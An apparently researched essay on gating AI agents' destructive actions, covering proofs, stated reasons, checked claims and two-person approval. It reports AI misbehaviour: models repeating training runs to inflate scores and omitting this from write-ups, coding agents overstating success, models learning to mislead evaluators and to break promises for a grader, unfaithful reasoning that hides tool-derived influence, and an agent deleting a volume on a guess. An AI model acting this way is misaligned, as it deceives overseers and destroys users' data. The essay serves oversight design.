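None of the six actions that got through broke a stated condition. Five were deletions within a limit of five files, and the gate blocked the next deletion in that sequence. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and Koomullil had given the tool for moving files no rule about age. It is debatable whether the five deletions were unsafe, since the rules explicitly allowed them, but the specification was clearly wrong to omit the age rule.

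The gate also allowed all six of the harmless but destructive actions in the test. Six is too few to show that false refusals are rare, because a gate that wrongly refused a third of such actions would still allow all six about 9% of the time. The gate did refuse one harmless request to inspect a file outside the permitted folder, but this refusal is not counted in the false-refusal rate because inspecting a file is not destructive.

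### Counting both kinds of error

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) offers a way to count such errors. It proposes that a gate certify an agent's whole plan, so that it catches combinations of individually permitted actions, such as six queries to a database with a limit of five. The certifying component, called a Permissibility Machine, can certify a plan, refuse it, or pass it to a human or a stronger checker. Its certificates can contain approvals and records as well as proofs. The requirements grow with the risk, from a simple log to evidence of authority and compliance for irreversible actions.

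The share of plans that the machine certifies is

y = 1 − g − m + u

where *g* is the share of all plans that the policy forbids, *m* is the share that the policy permits but the machine fails to certify, and *u* is the share that the policy forbids but the machine certifies anyway. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans and the policy forbids 10. If the machine fails to certify 20 of the permitted plans and certifies two forbidden ones, it lets 100 − 10 − 20 + 2 = 72 plans run. The total alone would not reveal either kind of error.

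Liu Yanglet and colleagues also prove that if the machine certifies only permitted plans, and only certified plans run, then every plan that runs is permitted. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the hard part is making them true. "Permitted" also means only that the written policy permits the plan. Measured against Koomullil's written rules, *u* was zero, even though six actions from the list of attacks got through.

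Some missed certificates are unavoidable in principle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents its title as a theorem. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds a limit on any sound verification system whose certified cases a computer could list one by one, and more computing power does not remove it. This probably matters little for everyday actions. The obligations in the travel contract need only arithmetic and a short list of approved recipients, and a company that deletes volumes can choose equally simple conditions.

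### The wider case for provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to do more than check single tool calls. In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for mathematical guarantees as the basis for controlling artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification according to the model. In the volume 17 example, these are D, C and the proof checker. Ciliberto and colleagues present their contracts as a version of this approach for agents that use tools.

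In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that software and hardware will soon face much more capable attackers, and that formal proof is the only practical way to be sure that a whole class of attackers cannot break a given protection. An untrusted AI could propose a design or an action together with a proof, which a trusted system could check with little computation before accepting the proposal.

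*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, identifies two critiques as the most substantive. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules from which to prove that an action is harmless. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

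Harm may be hard to specify. A commenter on Dickson's post describes a program that exchanges ordinary messages with a database server on the internet and triggers a bug nobody knows about. A programmer can prove that the program sends only certain messages, but to prove that it damages nothing else, the programmer would first have to describe every way other people's systems can fail.

Omohundro replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. Omohundro also argued that the known fundamental laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience and that engineering disciplines already have formal models built on them. Another commenter answered that engineers cannot derive most everyday behaviour from those laws, and instead rely on measurements and add large safety margins for effects they can't model. Agustín Martínez Suñé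 replied to a different part of Dickson's critique, pointing out that a specification can limit the probability of harm rather than promise no failures. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still comes from the world model, so errors in the model can make it wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write a model that is broad enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. A safe model has to include everything that can happen, and it may include more. If D includes the possibility that deleting volume 17 might damage any other volume in the account, it will never lead to a false guarantee, but no agent could ever prove that a deletion is acceptable. If D covers only the deletion's effects on live data, proofs are easy but, at a company like Railway, worthless. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it "risible" to claim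 that useful models of this kind are feasible for the real world. Another commenter there also considers most of the programme immature, but thinks AI could help secure software in this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such world models as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

The critics are persuasive about harm in the open world, but much less so about a hosting company's own storage. People built that storage and can inspect it, for instance to find out where the backups are, and they can change it if it is too hard to model. An agent that publishes code could prove that the code contains none of the company's listed passwords, but not that the code will never break anything on a stranger's computer. The second premise therefore holds for conditions about records that one party controls, such as budgets,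 approved recipients and numbers of copies, and it weakens as the effects spread to people and systems that nobody has modelled.

### What better provers change

For decades, the main practical objection to proofs was that people had to write them by hand. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro reported that several experts predicted AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has reached that level and now proves research-level theorems, and Lean can check the proofs. Proving that a booking stays within a budget is far easier. Ciliberto and colleagues count on this progress and let the agent hand the proof to a separate prover.

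Better provers should therefore reduce the number of harmless actions that a gate refuses for lack of a proof. They don't help with a false obligation, such as the one for the Hotel Belvedere, and they can't detect that the company forgot to mention the accounts.

AI can also help write specifications, but with less success so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents' plans, finds that when systems translate ordinary language into formal conditions, the results are usually well formed but often change the meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated condition gives false assurance. The survey also finds that only runtime monitoring, which tracks an agent's steps as they happen, has a record of use in real products.

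Translation is harder to automate than proof because it lacks a checker. Lean can reject a wrong proof within moments, and the prover can try again. No program can check whether "every customer record has a restorable copy" is exactly what the company meant, because the company may never have written down what it meant, or even thought about it.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest an AI assistant that drafts the conditions, explains them in plain language, and looks for unwelcome outcomes that the draft would allow. For a holiday, it might present a trip with the flight and hotel on different dates and ask whether that is acceptable. For volume 17, it might describe an outcome where every customer record is safe but the accounts are gone. Nobody has tested how many of these outcomes an assistant would find, and a person would still have to recognise each one as a problem.

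Until somebody closes those gaps, a stronger prover can make them more dangerous. An agent looking for the cheapest way to cut a storage bill will consider every deletion that C and D allow, including those they allow by mistake. The gate would refuse some of those deletions by luck if a weak prover failed to justify them, but a strong prover will find a valid proof for each one.

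## Reasons the agent gives, and how they can be gamed

A proof won't protect last year's accounts if the company forgot to mention them. A human supervisor who knew nothing about volume 17 could still ask the agent why it wants to delete that volume, and the answer might reveal a mistake that nobody had thought to forbid. But an agent can always supply an answer, so the answer may not satisfy the argument's third premise, that an artifact is evidence about the action and not merely text that gets it approved.

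Suppose the agent's stated reason is that volume 17 is unused. The cause of its choice may be something else, such as the word "old" in the volume's name. The company could test this by renaming the volume and running the agent again. A claim is a statement that someone else can check, such as that no server has used volume 17 since 1 March. The claim may be true even if the agent chose the volume because of its name. If the agent admits that it did so, its explanation is accurate, but the decision is still bad.

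The gate mostly has to check whether the agent's claim is true, because a wrong deletion does the same damage whatever led the agent to it. What led the agent to it matters more to whoever decides whether to keep using the agent, because an agent that goes by names may eventually delete something called "old" that a server still needs.

### Testing for causes

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests explanations for it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that produces random numbers. The program's parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", so the names were a cause of the error.

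In another case, closer to an agent's work, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it replied that the file was missing.

For each behaviour, CHIVE runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind, for about $1 to $2 in total. It also writes an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because they expect many explanations to be partly wrong. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour. For now, the dependable way to establish a cause is to run the agent many times on altered inputs, which suits an audit better than a decision about one deletion.

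### How faithful are stated reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer, and they often test it by planting a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) uses, the model first answers a question correctly. The researchers then add a hint that points to a wrong answer and look at the cases in which the model switches to it:

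faithfulness = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation by Young in which faithfulness scores for 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

Models also give misleading reasons on ordinary questions, not just on artificial ones with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models, asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argue for "yes" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one production model but was only 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. The low figure doesn't show that a model's reasons are reliable in general, because these are 2025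 models and the test catches only one kind of unfaithfulness.

Agents add a further difficulty because they get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The researchers checked whether the answer followed those leanings and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow them.

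In all 15 models, that decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. The decision also appeared less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary.

For oversight, the important figure is how often an answer follows the information without any record of the decision:

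unrecorded influence = (share of answers that follow it) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's leanings and the reasoning records this in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's leanings with no record of this in the reasoning. In every model, the unrecorded share was higher for information from tools than for the user's leanings.

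Asking for better reasons did not reliably help. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning about user messages got worse. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

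Gema and colleagues studied opinions, not deletions, and the language models they used as judges did not fully agree with one another. Still, an agent that manages storage learns almost everything about volume 17 through tools. If its reasoning has the same weakness, its explanation is least complete about what it learned from those tools, which is the information that matters most.

Training can raise or lower faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work in which rewarding a model only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. *CRoS* reports that a different reward improves both faithfulness and accuracy.

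An agent's stated reason can be grounds for refusing an action even when it is too unreliable to be grounds for allowing one. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had written this beforehand, a gate could reasonably have blocked the request, whereas a claim to be certain would not have been a further reason to approve it.

### Reports that overstate results

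Agents also report on work they have already done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. When their ideas made little difference, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score. Their records show that both recognised this would inflate the result. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

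The write-ups also described methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They were misleading because of what the models left out, so a checker that tested each sentence for truth could have passed them.

Agents also overstate their success in everyday programming. Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, analyses real conversations in which an agent admitted that an earlier report had been wrong. Overstated success was the most common fault. Handling these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes. The sample includes only errors that agents admitted, so it can't show how common or serious the unadmitted ones are.

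For volume 17, the operator may require a final backup before the deletion. These studies give reason to doubt the agent's own report that the backup is complete. The gate should instead get specific facts from the backup service, such as when the backup finished and whether a test restore worked, so that an omission shows up as an empty field.

### Turning an explanation into claims

Zhu and Wang's explanation-bound tool execution, from July 2026, applies this idea to the agent's whole explanation. The agent fills in a form with typed claims, which are entries of a fixed kind, such as an operation, a target or an amount. A server checks them against its own records. The form also has room for a prose summary, but the summary doesn't affect the decision.

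Each comparison contributes to one of three outcomes. If a claim contradicts an important fact, the server denies the action. If a fact is missing, or the agent understates the risk or admits to being very unsure, the server sends the action for review. It allows the action only if everything matches and the action is not high-risk. The server then combines this result with those of the ordinary permission check and the controls on the action's effects:

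final decision = the strictest of the three results, where allow < review < deny

The agent's explanation can therefore tighten a decision but never loosen one.

For amounts, Zhu and Wang require that

amount in the request ≤ amount in the claim ≤ amount in the mandate

Suppose a mandate lets an agent pay a seller up to $500, and the agent claims it will pay at most $450. A request for $430 passes, but one for $480 fails because it exceeds the claim, even though the mandate would cover it. If the agent claims up to $600, the server denies even a request for $430.

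Those refusals are useful even though the user has authorised any payment within the mandate, because a mismatch between the agent's claim and its request suggests that something has gone wrong. If an agent claims that it will delete one volume and its request covers 40, either the agent has made a mistake or someone has interfered, and in either case it is safer not to delete anything.

For volume 17, suppose the operator's order covers up to five idle volumes. The form might look like this, with a rule about idle time that the provider would have to add:

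| Claim | Agent's entry | What the server compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete | The order permits deletion | Match |
| Target | Volume 17 | The request names volume 17 | Match |
| Number of volumes | 1 | The request covers 1 and the order allows 5 | Match |
| Idle time | At least 90 days | The provider's log shows 112 days | Match |
| Risk | High | The provider classes deletion as high-risk | Match, but requires review |
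| Outside text the agent has read | None | The server's record shows none | Match |
| Uncertainty | Low | Nothing | No effect |
| Summary | "Nobody needs it" | Nothing | No effect |

The server sends the request for review because deletion is high-risk. It would deny the request if the request named volume 71, or if the agent had read a stranger's email without listing it on the form. After a reviewer approves, the server has to look up the facts again before the deletion runs. But protecting the accounts depends on the claim "nobody needs it", and the server has nothing to check that claim against.

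### What the tests of explanation-bound execution measured

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, 17 for each of eight kinds of task, and their system gave the specified result in every one. They also removed parts of the check to see what each contributed. The table shows how many scenarios each version allowed, out of the 96 that contained a serious contradiction.

| What the gate requires | Contradictions allowed |
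|---|---|
| Any explanation in prose | 60 of 96 |
| A correctly completed form, with no check of its contents | 55 of 96 |
| A form that matches the request | 35 of 96 |
| A form that matches the request and the server's other facts | 0 of 96 |

Requiring a structured form was hardly better than requiring text of any kind. Most of the improvement came from comparing the entries with something the agent hadn't written. But the same rules defined both the system and the correct answers, so both omit any contradiction the researchers didn't think of. The perfect score therefore shows that the program follows its specification, but not that it would keep a company safe.

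They also asked four hosted models to fill in forms for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The gate's decision matched the specified one in 71 of 96 first attempts. After the models received feedback, the figure fell to 66, because eight forms got worse and three got better. GPT-OSS and Qwen got every first attempt right, while Nemotron often produced unreadable forms. In the 64 attempts where the correct decision was to deny, the gate never allowed the action, but it sometimes asked for a review. The prompts contained all the facts the models needed, so the test measured how accurately they could complete a form and didn't show whether they would describe their own work honestly.

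In a third test, based on banking tasks from AgentDojo, the gate would have sent all 12 attacks to review anyway because it treats such payments as high-risk. Checking the claims changed "review" to "deny" in all 12. This saves a reviewer's time and prevents careless approvals, but it didn't stop any attack that would otherwise have run immediately. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, the organisation behind the software that the system builds on.

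Google Cloud's Key Access Justifications, a commercial product, already uses a simpler kind of machine-readable reason. It attaches a code to requests for a customer's encryption key, showing, for example, that the customer started the request or that it responds to a third party's demand for data. The customer can set a policy that refuses the key for certain codes. Such a policy is quick and consistent, but Google supplies both the request and the code, so the customer has to trust Google to label its own requests correctly. An agent that chose its own codes would have to be trusted in the same way.

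### When agents learn to pass

A developer may reward an agent in training for completing tasks, and an agent behind a gate can't complete a task without passing the gate. Even without further training, a company that tries several agents will tend to keep the one the gate refuses least. Both practices favour agents that pass more often, which an agent can do by proposing better actions or by submitting better artifacts for the same actions.

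Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 are not, and a gate judges its written reasons:

| | Acceptable deletions that pass | Unacceptable deletions that pass | Total that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 |
| After training | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94 |

The proposals are the same, but harmful deletions have tripled. Before training, an acceptable deletion was three times as likely to pass as an unacceptable one, so a pass was useful evidence that a deletion was acceptable. After training, the two are almost equally likely to pass. A manager who saw only the totals would think the agent had improved.

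There is evidence that training can have this effect on people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained models on rewards based on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The models did not get better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

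Models can also learn to do whatever they believe is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

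| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an ordinary version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with one trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The o3 versions were not finished products, and the effect varied between tasks, so the figures don't show how often a released agent would behave this way.

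Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a working agent as a grader, so a gate is one too. The 9% is therefore encouraging. A model that seeks the grader's approval will mostly keep its promises if it believes the grader rewards honesty. But such an agent has a reason to make true claims only where the gate can detect false ones.

Some researchers train the checker along with the model. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one, the verifier, judge them. The large model was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" prover, and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier was trained on both kinds of solution. As training went on, people working under time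 pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately.

This is promising for a gate, because the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check. But the method needs problems with known answers, and it may take six months to find out whether deleting volume 17 was a mistake.

### Who controls the evidence?

An artifact is easier to game the more of its evidence the agent controls. This table ranks the artifacts from the most exposed to the least:

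| Artifact | Who controls the evidence | What can improve while the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason in prose | The agent | Everything a reader finds convincing |
| Report of the agent's own tests or work | Mostly the agent | The choice of results to mention |
| Approval based on the agent's summary | The approver, but the agent selects the facts | The summary |
| Claims checked against records | Whoever keeps the records | The choice among true claims, if the form leaves a choice |
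| Proof of a stated condition | Whoever wrote the condition and the tool model | The search for harmful actions that the condition allows |
| An order naming the exact action, signed before the agent started | The person who gave it | Almost nothing |

The ranking covers only how easily each artifact can be gamed. An artifact near the bottom, such as the operator's order to delete volume 17, can still be poor evidence that an action is wise. The ranking also assumes that the agent can't alter the records. An agent that manages storage can change some of the facts about that storage, so the gate should rely on facts recorded before the task began or on facts from a service the agent can't write to.

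An agent can game a justification even when every claim in it is true. If the form asks for any three facts that support the deletion, the agent can learn which three to mention, so the provider should set the questions in advance.

A company can measure the problem directly by having the agent prepare artifacts in a test system for actions the company knows are unacceptable, and recording how many pass. If that number rises with each new version of the agent, the gate is losing its value, regardless of the overall pass rate. The company should keep these test results out of the agent's training.

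### What happens when people have to give reasons

Institutions have long required people to justify certain acts, and in one trial this worked even though nobody checked the reasons. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues studied 248 clinicians in 47 American practices for 18 months. They randomly assigned the practices to different combinations of three interventions, or to none. One intervention, accountable justification, prompted clinicians for a reason when they ordered an antibiotic for a condition it doesn't help. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left it blank, the record showed no justification. Cancelling the order dismissed the prompt.

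| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |

Inappropriate prescribing fell substantially even in the control group, perhaps because all the clinicians had received training and knew they were in a study. Requiring a reason lowered it by about seven more percentage points. The effect partly faded in the year after the researchers removed the prompts. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it continued to fall in the control group.

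The FBI had a stricter rule with worse results. When it applies to a special court for permission to put someone under surveillance, its agents must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. In March 2020, the US Justice Department's Inspector General reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI couldn't find the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, averaging about 20 per application. The department later told the court that only a few of the errors were serious enough to matter to its decision.

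These files were a full justification artifact, since anyone with access could compare each statement with its source, but that comparison was the weak point. Supervisors had signed off on the files, and officials told field offices in advance which applications they would review for accuracy. An office could then look for missing documents before the review, so the reviews showed little about the state of the files when the FBI applied to the court.

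Many patient record systems let hospital staff open a record outside their normal permissions if they enter a reason, because refusing access in an emergency could be fatal. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of such access at a Norwegian hospital and found that the exception had become routine. Staff had used it to open the records of 54% of the patients whose records they viewed, and 43% of users had relied on it. Many of the reasons were standard phrases or otherwise uninformative, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. The few informative reasons did show which ordinary tasks the normal permissions had failed to cover.

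Unlike the other two rules, the antibiotic prompt appeared only when a clinician was about to do something that guidelines advise against, and cancelling the order was easier than defending it. The clinician's colleagues could also see the reason. The hospital's staff usually needed the record to do their jobs, so it was easiest to enter a reason and carry on. The FBI's agents wanted their applications to succeed and had little cause to expect an unannounced check. These differences suggest explanations but don't prove them, because the three settings are very different and only one of the studies was an experiment.

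The antibiotic prompt probably worked because clinicians cared what their colleagues thought of them. An AI agent has no professional standing to lose, and writing a paragraph takes it almost no effort, so a company can't expect a compulsory explanation alone to restrain an agent as it restrained the clinicians. The company can still copy the other conditions by reserving the gate's questions for the few irreversible tool calls and by making the safe alternative easier than the justification, for instance by letting the agent archive volume 17 without giving a reason. It can also check a random sample of claims against the original records, without telling the agent in advance which ones.

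## Approval by a second person or system

When a company can't write down what makes a deletion acceptable, a second approver, whether a person or another system, can contribute knowledge and judgement that nobody has turned into a rule. For example, no record can confirm that volume 17 is unneeded, but someone in the finance department may know that it holds last year's accounts.

The gate can check that the right person approved the exact action the agent is about to take, but not whether that person understood the request or even read it. The value of an approval therefore depends on how often approvers notice that something is wrong.

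### Nuclear weapons, banks and software

The best-known version of the rule protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls it the two-person concept. Each unit marks out no-lone zones around weapons and their critical parts. At least two authorised people must be present during any task in these zones. Both must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong step promptly, and act to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone may not team up with someone inside it. It is a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person touches nothing.

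Some two-person rules are enforced physically. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes American missile silos where a launch requires two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced the 2013 instruction and kept the two-person concept. It also provides for split knowledge, so no single person has all the information needed to misuse a critical component.

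Banks call their version dual control. Two employees may each know half of the combination to a vault, so that neither can open it alone. For a large transfer, one employee enters the payment and another releases it.

In software operations, approval by a second person is usually called multi-party authorization. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain how Google uses it for access to live systems and data. They prefer approvals for narrow requests, such as a call to a small function that does one thing, because the approver then knows precisely what they are authorising. Approving a colleague's entry into a group of administrators, by contrast, authorises everything that the group can do. They also tie some requests to a ticket or case number that software can check. If an employee opens a customer's payment details, for instance, the system can confirm that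 the case belongs to that customer.

Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or anyone standing over their desk. They advise companies to build an approval system only after making sure that people can say no. A company can also let approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, or have an independent person audit a share of approvals.

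Companies can now buy this kind of control. Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes a feature that lets customers of its office software choose which settings need a second administrator's approval to change. The data company Snowflake offers a similar feature for critical operations. Its *Multi-party Approval* gives the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account and disables the customer's encryption keys, which would leave all the data unreadable.

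### Dishonest insiders and honest mistakes

A second approver can stop a malicious insider or catch an honest error, and Barrett and colleagues list both among the benefits. A design that does one well may do the other badly.

To stop an insider, the company has to make sure that nobody can act alone. The approver needs separate credentials and must not be involved in the insider's plan, and the insider must not be able to choose or impersonate the approver. The approver doesn't have to redo the work, because having to recruit or deceive a colleague already makes the insider's plan harder to carry out and more likely to be discovered.

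Separate credentials do little to prevent an honest error, because the person who made it isn't trying to evade the approver. To catch the error, the approver has to understand the subject, have enough time, and preferably work out the answer before seeing the proposer's. A close colleague may be ideal for catching errors but a poor safeguard against fraud if the two are friends.

If two employees must approve before the provider deletes a volume, a lone saboteur can't delete one. But the second approval doesn't catch a mistake when both employees rely on the same wrong information. If the operator meant volume 17 and the screen shows volume 71, two employees who only read the screen will both approve the deletion. At Bybit, several people had to approve the transfer, and the false web page misled them all.

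AI agents create both problems. A hijacked agent acts like a bad insider, so the attacker's text must not reach the approver. An agent can also be mistaken, as an honest colleague can, and then the approver needs facts that the agent lacked. At PocketOS, an approver who looked up what the volume was for could have stopped the deletion, but one who relied on the agent's belief that the deletion would affect only staging would probably have approved it.

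Google found that its approvers all used the same centrally managed type of computer, so an attacker who could break into one could probably break into others. Barrett and colleagues describe a remedy in which the employee must also confirm a very risky request on a specially secured phone. This protects against an attack on the desktop computers but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend requiring both the phone confirmation and a second person's approval.

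### When two approvers miss the same error

Two approvers are independent, in the statistical sense, if one approver's missing an error doesn't make the other any more likely to miss it. If the first misses errors with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. When both have the same miss rate p, the formula becomes

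P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each approver misses 10% of errors:

- If they are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of errors.
- If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.
- If the correlation is 1, they miss exactly the same errors, and both miss 10%.

The second approver catches 90% of the errors that got past the first if their misses are independent, but only 45% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

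Approvers' misses can be correlated because they read the same faulty record, one tells the other what to expect, or they had the same training. Even without any of these, some correlation remains because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each approver independently misses 20% of the rest. Each approver then misses 10% of all errors, and both miss the same 2% (half of 0.2 × 0.2), twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

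A second approver can also make the first one careless. If both relax because they expect the other to catch problems, and each misses a third of errors, the two together miss 11% even if their mistakes are independent. One careful approver who misses 10% would do slightly better.

### Double-checking children's medicines

Hospitals have relied on second approvals for decades, particularly for children, whose doses often require a calculation. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Under hospital policy, a second nurse had to check the dose independently for most medicines, and the nurses were not supposed to share details that might influence the check.

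The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses. The nurses carried out a check for nearly all of them, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 3,296 cases (92.5%), one nurse first told the other details such as the drug's name or the amount. For the remaining 231 doses, the check was incomplete or missing.

A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Counting minor departures from policy, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 per 100 without one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, checking still had no clear association with errors.

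Where checking was optional, the nurses checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and these had fewer errors than the unchecked doses (29 per 100, against 37). Perhaps nurses look for something specific when they choose to check, and check less attentively when they always have to. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences between the doses could explain the result.

The Sydney figures are evidence against the checks that nurses actually performed, but they include only 36 independent checks, too few to judge how well independent checking works. In an earlier simulation with planted errors, seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the error, compared with two of 22 pairs in the group assigned to single checks. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed it. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a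 30% lower risk of missed doses, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that the practice reduces errors in giving medicines.

Software can keep the two judgements separate, which is hard to do on a busy ward, where one nurse may say to the other, "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" The gate could hide the agent's proposal until the approver has looked at the account and entered the number of the volume that should be deleted. If the approver enters 17 and the agent has requested 71, the gate blocks the deletion.

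### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera against a database). Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it, so an AI system can't count as one of the two. Both people need the necessary competence, training and authority.

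The exception is broad, covering law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most harm in these areas. According to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't prohibit the second person from knowing the first one's answer. Even an explicit prohibition may have little effect, as the Sydney nurses showed.

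The two-person rule does not apply yet. After amendments published in July 2026, the new date for this category of high-risk system is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. The rule covers only biometric identification, so it won't require a second approval when an agent deletes data or sends a payment.

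### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to need its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic switched most of its individual and team subscribers to auto mode, in which a language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks proposed actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

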